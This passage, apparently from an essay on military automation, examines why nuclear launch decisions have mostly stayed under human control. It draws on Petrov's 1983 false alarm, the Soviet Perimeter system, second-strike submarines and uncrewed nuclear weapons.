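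If short warning times made automation inevitable, the decision to launch nuclear weapons would be an obvious one to automate. Altmann and Sauer put the flight time of ballistic missiles at 10 to 30 minutes, and detecting them takes up part of that. A leader who waits too long may lose missiles in their silos, so some nuclear powers have planned to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land.

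Yet in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments, according to Horowitz. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't check the software, so these political statements are evidence of what governments want others to believe as well as of what they do.

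A false alarm in 1983 shows how a person can catch a machine's error. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new, thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and learned that ground radars had detected nothing. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction. A program that launched on the satellite data alone would have treated the alarm as real.

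Caution is only part of the explanation, because a secure nuclear power also gains little from speed. A country with submarines that can survive an attack can retaliate hours later, so it loses much less by waiting. In the two-by-two game, these submarines, like the jam-proof link, raise the payoff for a side that keeps human control while its rival gives it up. Horowitz similarly concludes that the more confident a state is that it could strike back, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI.

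Nuclear command shows that automation isn't inevitable everywhere, but it is weak evidence about missile defence. A leader has minutes to decide, while a ship's crew may have 2 seconds, and firing back the next day wouldn't undo a hit on the ship.

The Soviet Perimeter system is a partial counterexample. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order. Software would thus have taken over a step that normally belonged to the leadership, although there were still people further down the chain. The system might also have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to ensure retaliation even if they died could wait for better information.

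Perimeter is weak evidence that automation spreads from one rival to the other. The American system for sending launch orders also ran automatically once it had started, but a person had to start it. That may reflect American restraint, or American officials may not have known enough about Perimeter to feel pressure to match it. Uncrewed nuclear weapons are a clearer case of one side not following the other. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed an uncrewed nuclear bomber. The United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its new bomber, the B-21. The general in charge said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

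States that doubt their ability to strike back have more reason to automate, and Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan. A rival could create that doubt without automating any launch decisions, by using AI to track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz thinks such tracking would be harder than it sounds. A launcher can move after a drone sees it and before a missile arrives, and watching submarine routes would take an enormous number of sensors. But a government that expects to lose its missiles may turn to automation whether or not the tracking works.
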